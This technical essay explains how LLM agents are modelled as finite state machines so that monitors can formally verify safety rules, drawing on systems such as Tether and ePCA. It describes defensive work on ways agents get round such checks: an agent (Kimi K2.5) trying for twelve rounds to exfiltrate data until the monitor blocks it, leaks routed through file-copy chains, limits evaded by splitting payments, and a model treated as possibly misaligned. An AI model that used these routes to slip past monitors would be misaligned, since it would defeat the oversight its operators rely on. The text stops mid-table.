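# Modelling an AI agent as a finite state machine to verify its safety, and what the model leaves out

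## Agents, transition systems and safety properties

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tool calls or commands and receives their results. It can edit files, query databases, send email and spend money. Because it chooses each step itself, its owner would like some assurance beforehand that no sequence of steps ends in a leaked password or an unauthorised payment. Testing covers only the runs that somebody thought to try. Formal verification, which developed around hardware and concurrent programs, uses proofs instead. To apply it, an engineer describes the agent's situation by a few security-relevant attributes, such as its privilege level or whether it has read secret data, and describes each action by how it changes them. The result is a finite state machine, a model with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, small enough for a computer to check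 every reachable state.

### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle that Codex, the company's coding agent, runs through. The model receives a prompt and returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program around the model runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with the conversation.

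The concrete state at any moment is this transcript plus everything in the environment the agent acts on. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026), a proposal for a trusted layer between an agent's reasoning and its actions, defines the concrete state as "all data, files, credentials and messages". Nothing bounds the size of this state in advance. The model's context window limits how much text it can read in one call, but this helps a verifier little, because a window of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10^500,000 different prompts. The disks and remote services outside the window add further possible states.

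The environment is also open. Colleagues edit the same files, web pages change between visits, and an attacker can plant instructions in a document that the agent will read later (prompt injection). The same command can therefore have different effects in what looks like the same situation.

### States, actions and runs

A transition system is the standard mathematical description of something that moves from state to state. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a transition system for agents, which has five parts, ⟨S, A, δ, s₀, Φ⟩. S is the set of states and A is a finite set of actions. The transition function δ gives the next state, δ(s, a), from the current state s and the action a. The system starts in state s₀, and Φ is the safety condition that every state should meet.

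A run is a sequence s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂ and so on, in which δ produces each state from the one before. A state is reachable if some run arrives at it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which presents a rule language for agents, uses "trajectory" for much the same notion, but its states are the agent's internal picture of its situation, built from its latest observation. In Wu and colleagues' model, states describe the execution environment instead. That seems the better choice for security, since whether a file has leaked does not depend on what the agent believes about it.

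Suppose an agent buys office supplies, and a toy model of it has two attributes, n (the number of purchases so far) and m (the dollars counted as spent). The only action, *buy*, adds 1 to n and 20 to m, and a rule permits it only while n is below 5. The start state is (0, 0), and the safety condition is m ≤ 100. Only six states are reachable: (0, 0), (1, 20), (2, 40), (3, 60), (4, 80) and (5, 100). All six meet the condition, so the toy system is safe.

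### Safety and liveness

Not every requirement on a run has the form of a safety condition. Some rule a thing out (no secret file reaches an outside server), while others demand that a thing happen eventually (the agent finishes the report). Computer scientists call the former safety properties and the latter liveness properties, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state for ever, and a property as a set of such sequences. A set P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P goes wrong at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it:

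σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and β ranges over all infinite continuations. A σᵢ that no β can extend into a sequence in P is usually called a bad prefix, as in RWTH Aachen's model-checking lecture *Safety and Liveness Properties*. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, because every finite beginning α has some continuation β that puts αβ in P. For example, an agent that has not yet finished the report may still finish it, however long it has been running.

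Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, an agent may be told to email the accounts to the auditor and to nobody else. The safety property is that no email with the accounts goes to anyone else, and the liveness property is that one eventually goes to the auditor. Requiring the agent to send the email within ten steps turns the liveness property into a safety property, because any violation is plain at step ten.

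The split matters because a component that watches a single run can enforce only safety. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in their system, which executes each command in a sandbox, traces its effects and releases them only if a policy allows. The system cannot enforce liveness. It also cannot precisely guarantee non-interference, the requirement that secret inputs do not affect public outputs, because checking that requires comparing several runs. An agent that does nothing satisfies every safety condition that its start state meets, so an agent can be proved safe and still never get any work done.

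### Invariants, and proofs one step at a time

An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. In the toy example, m ≤ 100 is an invariant, and listing the six states proves it. When there are many attributes or the numbers have no upper limit, listing is impractical, and the usual method is induction, which means showing that the condition is true at the start and that every permitted step from a state where it is true keeps it true. Such a condition is called an inductive invariant, and it holds after any number of steps.

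An invariant need not be inductive. In the toy example, m ≤ 100 is an invariant but is not inductive. It holds in the state (0, 100), where the agent has bought nothing but the counter stands at 100. The rule permits a purchase there because n is below 5, and the purchase leads to (1, 120), which violates the condition. No run reaches (0, 100), but checking one step in isolation does not exclude unreachable states. The proof therefore needs a stronger condition, "m = 20n and n ≤ 5". The start state satisfies it, since 0 = 20 × 0. If it holds and n is below 5, a purchase raises n to n + 1, which is at most 5, and m to m + 20, which equals 20(n + 1), so the condition still holds. It also implies m ≤ 100.

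Researchers first learned from practice that safety proofs rest on invariants, and Alpern and Schneider (1986) established the connection formally in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*. Induction is attractive for agents because an inductive invariant holds however long the agent runs. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies found by the end of May 2026. They judged runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing safety, but noted that its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. By November, Sistla and colleagues had machine-checked inductive proofs that were valid for action sequences of any length.

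### From the real system to the model

All of this concerns the model, but the owner of an agent cares about the real system. An abstraction map is a function h that links the two by sending each concrete state x of the real system to its abstract state h(x), the list of current attribute values. Since the list is short, h sends a vast number of concrete states to the same abstract state. For example, if the attributes are privilege and secret-data-read, two laptops with the same values for both have the same abstract state, even if their files are entirely different.

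The theory is decades older than language models. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, wanted to verify circuits with far too many states to enumerate; one of their examples, an arithmetic unit with 64 registers of 64 bits each, has more than 10^1300 reachable states. They demand two things of an abstract system before it counts as an approximation of the concrete one:

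1. If the concrete system can start in x, the abstract system can start in h(x).
2. If the concrete system can step from x to x′, the abstract system can step from h(x) to h(x′).

*S³* (2026) gives essentially the same definition for infinite systems, but explicitly requires that the abstract states together cover every concrete state. For safety to carry over from the abstract system to the concrete one, the attributes must also capture real harm: if x is unsafe, then h(x) must violate Φ.

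If a real run reached an unsafe state, applying h to each of its states would produce a run of the abstract system, by the two numbered conditions. By the third link, that abstract run would end in a state that violates Φ. But if every reachable abstract state has been proved to meet Φ, no such abstract run exists, so the real run cannot exist either. A model that supports this inference is called sound, meaning that a proof in the model carries over to the real system.

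A safety proof about a model is sound for the real system if the model allows everything the real system can do. Such a model is called an over-approximation, and it can be inaccurate in that it may also allow behaviour the real system never shows. In the toy example, suppose that real prices vary but never exceed $20. The model counts every purchase as $20, so its total is never below the real one, and the proof that the total stays within $100 also holds for real spending. Now suppose that one supplier adds a $15 delivery charge to a $20 item. Five such purchases cost $175, but the model still counts $100. The proof is still correct about the model, but it no longer shows that real spending stays within $100.

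A model that includes behaviours the real system may not have is less precise, meaning that it raises more false alarms. For example, the rule refuses an agent a sixth pen after it has bought five at $2 each, even though it has spent only $10. Sistla and colleagues make the same trade-off with files. If a script reads one file and then writes to another, their system treats this as a data flow from the first to the second, even if the written bytes had nothing to do with the first file. They expect this to avoid missed flows among the data they track, but to cause occasional false positives.

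A failed check is therefore harder to interpret than a successful one, because the violation may exist only in the model. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate this in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. Merging green and yellow into one abstract state, "go", gives the model a run that stays in "go" for ever, because the real step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The real light always returns to red. Splitting the merged state again removes the false violation but makes the model larger. The property in this example is a liveness property, but spurious violations of safety properties arise in the same way. Much of the work of designing an abstract state for an agent is deciding which of these splits are worth making.

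### The monitor

A model only describes an agent, so the rule "buy only while n is below 5" holds in the real system only if some component refuses the sixth purchase. This component, called the monitor, checks each proposed action and permits or blocks it. Sistla and colleagues write its effect as a modified transition function. If the policy allows action a in state s, the next state is δ(s, a), and if it denies the action, the state remains s.

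*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set three requirements for such a component, which it discussed as a "reference monitor". The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the threat was a malicious user who could run his own programs. The monitor must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its decisions can't be trusted. It must check every access, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. It must also be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". The report compared a Honeywell operating system of the time with these requirements. The system suspended its memory checks while its supervisor program was running, and the supervisor and its supporting software contained between 200,000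 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to examine completely.

The requirements apply to agents with little change. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* describes a case where the second one fails because the agent calls a deployment service directly from a shell, bypassing the trusted layer. The third is the hardest to meet. The components that Sistla and colleagues have to trust include the system-call tracer, the file-system layer, the network proxy, the code that infers abstract actions, and the kernel of the host operating system. An operating system is the sort of component whose size Anderson objected to. Sistla and colleagues' proofs cover the policy, which is much smaller, and they tested the inference code with randomly generated workflows and an adversarial agent.

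The language model is not among the trusted parts, and no one proves anything about it, because no general procedure can decide how an arbitrary agent will behave. The proof instead covers every sequence of actions that any agent could propose, so it still holds if the model is replaced. Wu and colleagues even treat the model as an adversary that may be misaligned or under an attacker's control. They assume that it has complete information about the rules and the verification logic and can plan over many steps, but cannot alter the monitor or act without going through it. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (2026) uses file deletion to show why the model can be replaced: a file system responds to a delete command in the same way whoever issued it, provided that the action or the state records every argument that matters, such as the path.

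### "Deliberately lossy but sufficient"

The difficulty lies in that proviso. Wu and colleagues project the open environment onto a tuple of attributes, s = ⟨α₁, α₂, …, αₖ⟩, each of which captures something necessary for enforcing the rules, such as privilege, information-flow status or execution context. They describe the abstraction as "deliberately lossy but sufficient for preserving all safety-critical properties".

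The abstraction is clearly lossy, since a handful of values replaces a whole computer and its surroundings. The claim that it is sufficient is much stronger, and Wu and colleagues assert it as part of the design without deriving it. Their safety theorem assumes that the abstraction is faithful. Much also depends on what "safety-critical" covers. If it means only the properties already written down in terms of the attributes, the abstraction is sufficient almost by definition, and the open question is whether the recorded values continue to match the real ones. If it means everything that could do serious harm, the claim is empirical, and a single harmful action that leaves every attribute unchanged would refute it. Wu and colleagues concede part of this in their limitations, where they write that the verifier establishes that no explicit rules are violated, not that no unsafe behaviour occurs.

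For the soundness argument, a tuple is sufficient if every unsafe concrete state corresponds to an abstract state that violates Φ, and if every real step, including the hidden steps a command takes, has a counterpart in the model. Neither condition follows from the mathematics of the finite machine, so checking the machine with a solver cannot establish them. Can a short list of attributes meet both conditions for an agent with a shell and a network connection, and for which kinds of harm?

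## Choosing the attributes that make up the abstract state

Designers of these models mostly start from a particular harm and work back to the facts needed for a rule against it. In the payment model of Wu and colleagues, for example, an agent may send up to 500 a day, but it could get round this limit by splitting a large payment into small ones or by raising the limit. The abstract state is (money sent, daily limit, privilege) and starts at (0, 500, 1). It includes money sent because three payments of 200 would each pass a check on a single transfer, even though together they exceed the limit. The daily limit is an attribute rather than a constant because one of the agent's actions can change it, and privilege is included because only a caller at level 10 or above may make that change.

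For an office network, Wu and colleagues define the abstract state as (network zone, taint, privilege). The zone is either the internal network or the public internet. Reading the confidential database permanently taints the session, and a tainted session may not enter the public zone. In their test, the language model Kimi K2.5 spent 12 rounds trying to move data out of the network. It read the database from the internal zone in round six, and in round seven the monitor refused its request to switch to the public zone. The rules permit reading the database and entering the public zone separately, so a state machine without the taint attribute would have to forbid one of them or miss the leak.

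Baheri and Wei, in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, describe a file-system sandbox with four yes-or-no attributes, which they call predicates. Three record whether the agent is in the protected directory, can write, and has confirmation for its change. The fourth is a latch, which becomes true when the agent issues a destructive call and then stays true. Harm can happen if the agent changes permissions in the production area before confirmation and then writes or deletes there, or if it deletes something elsewhere and then sends data out. The second route requires the latch because the deletion happens before the agent sends data, and a transition system keeps no record of the past except in its current state. Any earlier event that matters later therefore needs an attribute to record it. The taint and the running total in Wu and colleagues' models also record earlier events.

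Tether, a sandboxing system by Sistla and colleagues, has a richer state with three components. The context taint is a label for everything the agent has read so far. The privilege is either User or Admin. The third component is a map that labels each aspect of each resource. A resource is usually a file path or a network address, and an aspect is something like a file's content or size.

### How labels combine

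A label in Tether's sample policy has two parts, confidentiality (Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret) and integrity (Trusted < Untrusted), so there are 4 × 2 = 8 labels. One label is below another, written ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂, if it is no more restrictive in either part. Some pairs are not comparable. For example, a company inventory labelled (Sensitive, Trusted) is not comparable with a web page labelled (Public, Untrusted), because the inventory is more confidential but the web page is less trustworthy.

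A lattice is a set with an order of this sort in which any two elements have a least upper bound, called their join (⊔), and a greatest lower bound, called their meet (⊓). The join gives the label for mixed data. If a script combines the inventory and the web page in one file, the file's label is

(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted)

The label (Secret, Untrusted) is also above both, but it is not the least such label, so using it would block more than necessary. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) introduced this structure as a common framework for the systems of the time that restricted information flow. The lattice also keeps the state small. Merging sources in a different order gives the same join, and joining the same label twice changes nothing, so a file assembled from a thousand sources needs one label rather than a list of those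 sources.

Under Tether's main update rules, the context taint becomes the join of the old taint and the resource's label when the agent reads a resource. When the agent writes to a file from its own context, the file's label becomes the join of its old label and the context taint. Copying a file instead replaces the destination's label with the join of the source's label and a label for the destination's directory, so copying a public template over a sensitive report can make the report public again. The context taint never goes down. Sistla and colleagues left out declassification, the standard action for deliberately lowering a label, because their policy did not need it.

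### One taint for the session, or one label per file

Sistla and colleagues illustrate the map's purpose with a running example. An agent is allowed to upload a status report to an outside site but must not send the company's inventory there. It first uploads the report, which is harmless. It then overwrites the report with the inventory and uploads the report again with the same command. Finally, it copies a public template to a separate status file and uploads that file.

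Suppose the only relevant attribute is one taint for the whole session. If copying the inventory sets the taint, a rule against uploads from tainted sessions stops the leak but also blocks the harmless status file. If copying does not set it, the rule allows both uploads. A rule based only on the taint cannot distinguish the two uploads, because the taint has the same value for both. Adding the report's name to the rule would fix this case, but the agent could choose another file name. With a label per file, the copy makes the report Sensitive and leaves the status file Public. The single rule "upload only public files" is then correct for all three uploads, even if the inventory passes through several temporary files first.

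The alternative is to keep a log of past actions and search it. Sistla and colleagues compare their system with Dogwood, a rule language from Amazon Web Services that matches patterns in a log of tool calls. Such a rule has to spell out each chain of copies it should match. Covering chains of up to k steps with m kinds of copying action takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. For three kinds of copying action and up to four steps, that is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, none of which matches a five-step chain. A rule against uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory catches every chain, but it also blocks the harmless status file.

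Tether labels more than a file's content because other parts of a file can also carry data. For example, a script that has read a secret could create an empty file with the secret in its name. So when a command creates a file, the label for the new file's metadata includes the labels of everything the process has read.

The advantage over a session taint lasts only while the agent moves sensitive data without reading it. Everything the agent has read shares one context taint, since a language model may draw on any part of its context when it writes. The upload rule in the sample policy checks the join of the file's label and this taint. Once the agent has displayed the inventory on its own screen, it can no longer upload even the harmless status file, unless the destination is on an approved list. A recursive text search is also enough to remove the advantage, because it opens every file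 in a folder and Tether assumes that the agent has read them all.

### Counting the states

Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and thirty give 2³⁰, about a billion. A program that examined a million states a second would take 18 minutes to check every state with thirty attributes and 36 years with fifty. Attributes with more than two values increase the total faster. In Tether, the context taint has 8 possible values, privilege has 2, and the map has 8³ = 512 when it holds one label for each of three files, which makes 8 × 2 × 512 = 8,192 states. Each additional file multiplies this by eight. If each of the three files has separate labels for its content, location, permissions, owner, group and size, there are 18 labels and about 3 × 10¹⁷ states.

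| Model | Attributes | States |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, office | zone, taint, privilege | 4 for each privilege level |
| Baheri and Wei, sandbox | four yes-or-no facts | 16, plus end states |
| Wu and colleagues, payments | money sent, limit, privilege | 501 permitted, if amounts are whole numbers and the limit stays at 500 |
| Sistla and colleagues, three files | context taint, privilege, one label per file | 8,192 |

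These figures count combinations, some of which a run may never reach. In the office model, for example, no run reaches the state in which a tainted session is in the public zone.

The number of states hardly affects the monitor while the agent is running, because the monitor stores only the current state. It matters more when someone wants to check every state or estimate the model from logs. Baheri and Wei estimate theirs from logs. Their 16 states and six tools give 96 pairs of state and action, and they have to estimate how likely each outcome is for each pair. When they tested the sandbox model's assumptions statistically, only 15 of the 96 pairs had enough data. In another experiment, on a small grid, they logged 12,000 episodes of 16 steps and allotted 672 observations to each of 200 pairs. One more yes-or-no attribute would double the number of pairs and halve the observations for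 each. Since their margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, it would grow by about 40%. An attribute that an engineer adds just in case therefore makes the estimates less precise, even if it never causes a false alarm.

### Finite models and symbolic ones

Wu and colleagues call their abstract system a "finite, enumerable projection" of the open world. This is true of the office model if there are finitely many privilege levels. Whether it is true of the payments model depends on details that the tuple doesn't specify. If amounts are whole numbers and the limit stays at 500, the running total has 501 permitted values, or 50,001 if amounts go down to hundredths. But a caller at privilege level 10 can set the limit to any number, so the total has no maximum and the model has infinitely many states.

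This is not a problem for their check, because the check never lists the states. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, Booleans and similar data can be made true. The solver receives the current total, the proposed amount and the limit, and checks whether they are consistent with the rules. A model that describes its states by formulas instead of listing them is called symbolic.

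Tether's model is also symbolic. Its map covers the infinitely many possible file paths. It stays manageable because a short list of pattern rules defines the starting labels, with a default for everything else, and each action changes the labels of only a few resources. For example, one rule labels any path ending in "/id_rsa", the usual name for a private key, as Secret. Sistla and colleagues prove their safety conditions in Lean, a proof assistant, by induction over the sequence of actions, so the proofs hold for any number of files.

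Baheri and Wei, on the other hand, need a finite list of states, because they compute a worst-case probability of harm for each one. A designer in that position must cap or round the unbounded attributes, and any rounding must be in the safe direction. If the payment model rounded each payment up to a multiple of 10, the total could take only 51 values. This is sound, like counting every office purchase as $20, but fifty payments of 1 would use up the whole limit of 500. If the model rounded down, an agent could make any number of payments of 9 without changing the recorded total. A designer could also make a file map finite by labelling a fixed list of files separately and giving all the others one shared label. For those other files, the shared label would have the same weakness as a session taint.

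### Refining attributes from counterexamples

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues describe abstraction as "typically a manual process, requiring considerable creativity and insight", and they set out to automate it in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*. Their program derives a coarse initial model from the control structure of the system being verified, then checks the property on that model. If the property holds, verification is complete. If not, the program produces a counterexample, an abstract run that ends in a violation, and tries to replay it on the real system. If the replay succeeds, the fault is real. If it fails, the counterexample is spurious, so the program splits the abstract state that caused the failure and checks the refined model.

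The copied-file example shows what a split does. Suppose an agent can do only two things, copy the inventory over the report and upload the status file. The initial model has one attribute, the session taint, and counts any upload from a tainted session as a leak. The checker therefore reports a violation when the agent copies and then uploads. On the real system this upload leaks nothing, because the status file is still public. The abstract state "tainted" combines two groups of concrete states. In the states that the run reaches, which *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* calls dead-end states, the status file is public. In the others, which it calls bad states, the status file contains the inventory and an upload would leak it, but no run reaches them. Refinement separates the two groups by adding the attribute "the status file is sensitive", in effect a per-file label, which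 removes the false violation.

Refinement often takes more than one round. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes a version that starts with no predicates and adds some after each spurious counterexample. Each addition rules out abstract paths to an error that are the same length as the counterexample, but paths of other lengths may remain and need further rounds. Choosing the best split is also hard. According to *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (2009), when states are the contents of a memory, finding the coarsest split that separates dead-end states from bad ones is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, so programs use rules of thumb instead. The usual rule puts the leftover states with the bad ones, and the same paper gives an example where this leads to an extra round of refinement that the opposite choice would have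 avoided.

Clarke and colleagues tested their method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells) and 10,000 lines of code. The method suits chip designs because they specify exactly what the circuit does next, so the program can replay a counterexample to determine whether it is real. Nobody has such a description for an agent with a shell and a network connection, which makes the replay step the hard part.

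### Learning attributes from logs

The abstract states can instead be derived from logs. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds a predicate tree from recorded runs of an agent. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the recorded variables, such as whether the agent has written any files yet. The answers lead each concrete state to a leaf, which is its abstract state. The program then counts how often each tool call led from one leaf to another, and the model checker Storm uses these frequencies to compute bounds on the probability of success or failure. AgentGuard, an earlier system from the same line of work, needed a developer to write the mapping from logs to states by hand.

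The tree is built from the questions that best predict the agent's next tool call. Suppose a log has 100 snapshots, of which 50 precede a read and 50 precede a write. The uncertainty about the next call is 1 bit. If the question "has the agent written any files?" divides the snapshots into two groups of 50, one with 45 reads and 5 writes and the other with the reverse, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the question gains 0.53 bits. If reads and writes are equally likely whatever the answer to "was the last file secret?", that question gains nothing and is left out of the tree. This is a serious drawback for security, because a rule against leaks depends on whether a file is secret, whether or not secrecy affects what the agent usually does next. The developer also chooses which variables to record, so the tree cannot include an attribute that nobody logged.

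TriCEGAR is meant to include counterexample-guided refinement, but the prototype does not yet have the refinement loop. Koohestani and colleagues tested the prototype on a simple agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 ordinary runs and 1,000 with planted anomalies. It detected runs of abnormal length and runs with an unbalanced mix of reads and writes. When checking for imbalance, it also raised many false alarms. They attribute these to overly general abstract states, which refinement should split.

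Even with the loop in place, "spurious" would have a weaker meaning than it does for Clarke and colleagues. TriCEGAR would treat a counterexample as spurious if no logged run supports one of its steps, so an attack that has never happened before would count as spurious. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that a property verified on the model holds for the runs observed so far, with no guarantee about others. In terms of the soundness argument, the model over-approximates the log, not the real system.

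Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes of a competent agent that never took either of the harmful routes in their sandbox. From these logs they built one filter that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, so anything unseen had probability zero. It certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial controller then caused harm in all 200 repetitions. Their own filter, built from the same logs, assumes the worst about actions it has too little data on, and the adversary never succeeded against it. But an engineer chose that filter's attributes and listed the possible outcomes of each call, with only the probabilities taken from the logs.

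Other work on learned states has different aims. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small state machines from logs in milliseconds and uses them to predict an agent's next step or its failure. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to sort the logged actions and observations of penetration-testing agents into abstract categories, then learns a probabilistic model of their strategies. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, search for short programs that decide what an agent should remember. On two benchmarks of simulated tasks, these programs cut the agent's average input by up to 71% and 57% while it succeeded almost as often as before. The programs are readable, which would help an auditor see what they keep. But a state counts as sufficient in this work if the agent can complete its task, and an agent can complete most tasks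 without knowing which files are secret.

Logs may be more useful for finding faults in a set of attributes than for choosing the set. Baheri and Wei give a statistical test that can reveal a missing predicate. They warn against adding predicates in response and then certifying the result on the same logs, because their guarantee does not cover attributes chosen that way. They recommend separate logs for development and certification.

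### Attributes from experts

An expert can identify facts that matter even when no log shows why they matter. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) has the expert first write an ontology, a structured description of the things in a field, the processes they go through and the rules that apply. A language model then lists from it what each process reads and writes, which parts of the state each rule refers to, and what must be true before each process can begin. These lists determine what the state must contain.

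Sterling's main example is billing for drug tests under an Arizona health programme. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive result may have three definitive tests in 90 days, while one who tested positive in the past 30 days may have one every seven days. David, an imaginary patient in the higher tier, has a negative definitive test on 23 March. On 26 March a quick test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another definitive test the same day. A biller who still has David in the higher tier would count this as his second test in 90 days and expect the programme to pay. But the positive result has moved him to the lowest tier, so the programme will not pay for a second test within a week. Someone who knows the regulations would include the patient's tier in the abstract state at once, whereas a program that learned from logs might find that it matters only after a number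 of rejected claims.

Rules also show which attributes several agents must share. If one agent spends $45,000 and another spends $60,000 from a budget of $100,000, each purchase on its own is within the limit, but together they exceed it. The monitor therefore needs to see a shared state that includes the total spent by all the agents.

The evidence for the method is thin so far. Sterling reports using it in seven problem domains, which he calls a small sample. The examples he presents in detail, drug-test billing and the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, are fields with explicit rules and a limited number of processes. A general coding agent has no comparable rulebook. Sterling has a person write the ontology because, in the studies he cites, language models are worse than people at creating ontologies, although on one benchmark they are better at reasoning over an existing one. An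 expert can still leave something out or write a wrong rule, which the system will then enforce. Sterling suggests checking the rules by following a patient or a vulnerability through its life cycle and asking at each step whether they would block every change that should be impossible.

Even the right attribute is useful only if its value is current. David's tier prevents the billing error only if the 26 March result changes it before the biller relies on it.

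## Translating an agent's actions into abstract actions

The monitor matches each thing the agent does to an abstract action, which is an entry in the model's fixed catalogue of operations, and updates its attributes using the rule for that entry. The command alone doesn't always show which entry is right. A command that copies one named file to another is a copy, but a command that runs a Python script could be a copy, an upload, both or neither, depending on the script's contents and the state of the system when it runs. If the monitor records an upload as a read, the proofs about uploads still hold for the model but don't protect against the upload that actually happened.

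The translation can be inexact as long as the model over-approximates the real system, meaning that it includes everything the system can do. Recording a harmless write as a copy of a secret file may cause a false alarm, but the opposite mistake breaks the safety guarantee. To avoid that mistake, designers have tried making the agent declare its action in an unambiguous form, or running the command in isolation and observing what it does.

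### Declaring the action

In Wu and colleagues' framework, executable Proof-Constrained Action (ePCA), the agent must declare each action by submitting a payload, a short structured record that names the action and gives its parameters. It cannot issue commands. In one of their payment tests, the catalogue of actions had three entries, for paying, changing a policy and raising the agent's own privilege, and a request to pay 600 was `{"action": "pay", "params": {"amount": 600}}`. A validator compares the payload with a schema, which lists the permitted actions and the type of each parameter, and rejects anything that does not fit. The agent gets a syntax error if it adds a field explaining that the finance director has approved the payment, or if it invents an "approve" action.

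A fixed dictionary then maps an accepted payload to logic. If o is the money sent so far and ℓ the daily limit, with primes for the values after the action, a transfer of 350 becomes

o′ = o + 350 and ℓ′ = ℓ

and a change of the limit to 600 becomes ℓ′ = 600 and o′ = o. No language model takes part in this step, so persuasive wording has nothing to work on. The agent may attach its own proof that the action is safe, but the parser disregards it and builds the formula from the payload's parameters, which stops an agent from proving one thing and doing another. Wu and colleagues keep the catalogue small so that people can check every translation by hand.

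Other monitors use declarations with more context. The one in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) builds a descriptor from the action's type, the tool's arguments and the surrounding messages, then checks it against rules written in Datalog, a logic programming language. The monitor still relies on the tool to do what its name and arguments indicate.

### The fidelity assumption

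The dictionary connects the payload to a formula, but the safety theorem also needs the formula to match what the tool really does. Wu and colleagues assume this match and call the assumption Structured Intent Fidelity. When they introduce it, they explain that they need it as a boundary between the model's probabilistic reasoning and the formal check, but they don't state what it asserts. That becomes clear in the proof. Once the solver has found an action consistent with the rules, they use the assumption to conclude that the real execution mirrors the verified formula "without executing unmodeled side-effects".

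The proof therefore excludes such side effects by assumption. Suppose that the payment service charges a 2% fee, which the dictionary omits. The agent makes two transfers of 250. The model's total is 500, exactly the limit, so both pass, but 510 has left the account. Wu and colleagues express what a sound translation must achieve as

𝓔(j) ⊭ Φ ⇒ (s ∧ ⟦j⟧ ∧ Φ) ⊨ ⊥

Here 𝓔(j) is the real execution of payload j, ⟦j⟧ is its formula, s is the current state and Φ is the set of safety rules. If executing the payload would break the rules, its formula must contradict them. The second transfer breaks the limit when executed, but its formula is consistent with the limit, so the implication fails. A service with an unrecorded fee does not meet the theorem's assumption, so the theorem is still true but does not protect the account's owner from this transfer.

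Their payment test used a simulated budget, so it could hardly have exposed this kind of mismatch. They acknowledge that the model may diverge from the real system in open-ended settings, and they recommend the approach for protecting a short list of firm rules.

Some evidence on how often real tools do more than they declare comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents find and call tools. Each MCP tool has a name, an input schema and usually a description in ordinary language. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and used a language model to compare their descriptions with their code. Of the 17,030 tools with a usable description, 1,907 did not match it. For about a quarter of these, the main fault was an undeclared side effect, such as changing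 stored data or sending information to an outside server. The paper illustrates the problem with a weather tool that also saves the city in a history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

Shi and colleagues checked 400 of the verdicts by hand. They found 8 errors among the 200 tools flagged as mismatched and 5 among the 200 passed as consistent. If those error rates hold across the whole collection, it would contain about 2,200 mismatched tools, somewhat more than they counted.

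These descriptions are prose written to help a model choose a tool, and a schema written for security by an engineer who has read the code should be more accurate. But the study also lists stale documentation and gradual feature changes as causes, and both can affect even a carefully audited dictionary. An entry that is correct when audited can become wrong the next time the tool is updated, even if the payload, schema and formula stay the same.

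### Why a shell defeats declarations

A payment tool has separate parameters for the amount and the recipient, but a shell tool has a single parameter that accepts any string, so its schema gives the monitor almost no information about the action. Sistla and colleagues show the difference with Dogwood, the Amazon rule language that searches a log of tool calls. If the agent has a dedicated tool for copying files, the log records the source and the destination, and a rule can refer to both. If it has only a shell, the log records the text of the command, so a rule that matches the exact text of one copy command misses any other command that copies the same file.

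Better parsing of the command text helps, but it cannot reveal every command's effects. A single command can download a script and immediately run it, so its effects depend on a file that was not on the machine when the monitor checked the command. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell for agents, built at Microsoft on the premise that the effects of shell commands cannot reliably be predicted. Like Tether, the sandboxing system of Sistla and colleagues, the shell observes the command as it runs and applies the policy to its effects.

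### Observing the action

Tether runs each proposed command in a disposable layer over the real file system. The command can read the machine's files, but its changes go into a scratch directory. Meanwhile, a tracer records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, write data or contact a server. An inference program called Isolate turns this record into a sequence of abstract actions from a catalogue of eleven. If the policy allows all of them, Tether commits the changes to the real file system; otherwise it discards them.

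Network requests need separate treatment because nobody can take back data that has reached another server. A local proxy holds each outgoing request while the monitor checks the actions inferred so far, then forwards or drops the request.

Isolate keeps a set of source files for each process. Reading a file adds it to the set, and the set passes to downstream processes, such as the next program in a pipeline. The abstract action depends on what is in the set.

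| Observed behaviour | Abstract action |
|---|---|
| Writes a file after reading no local files | write |
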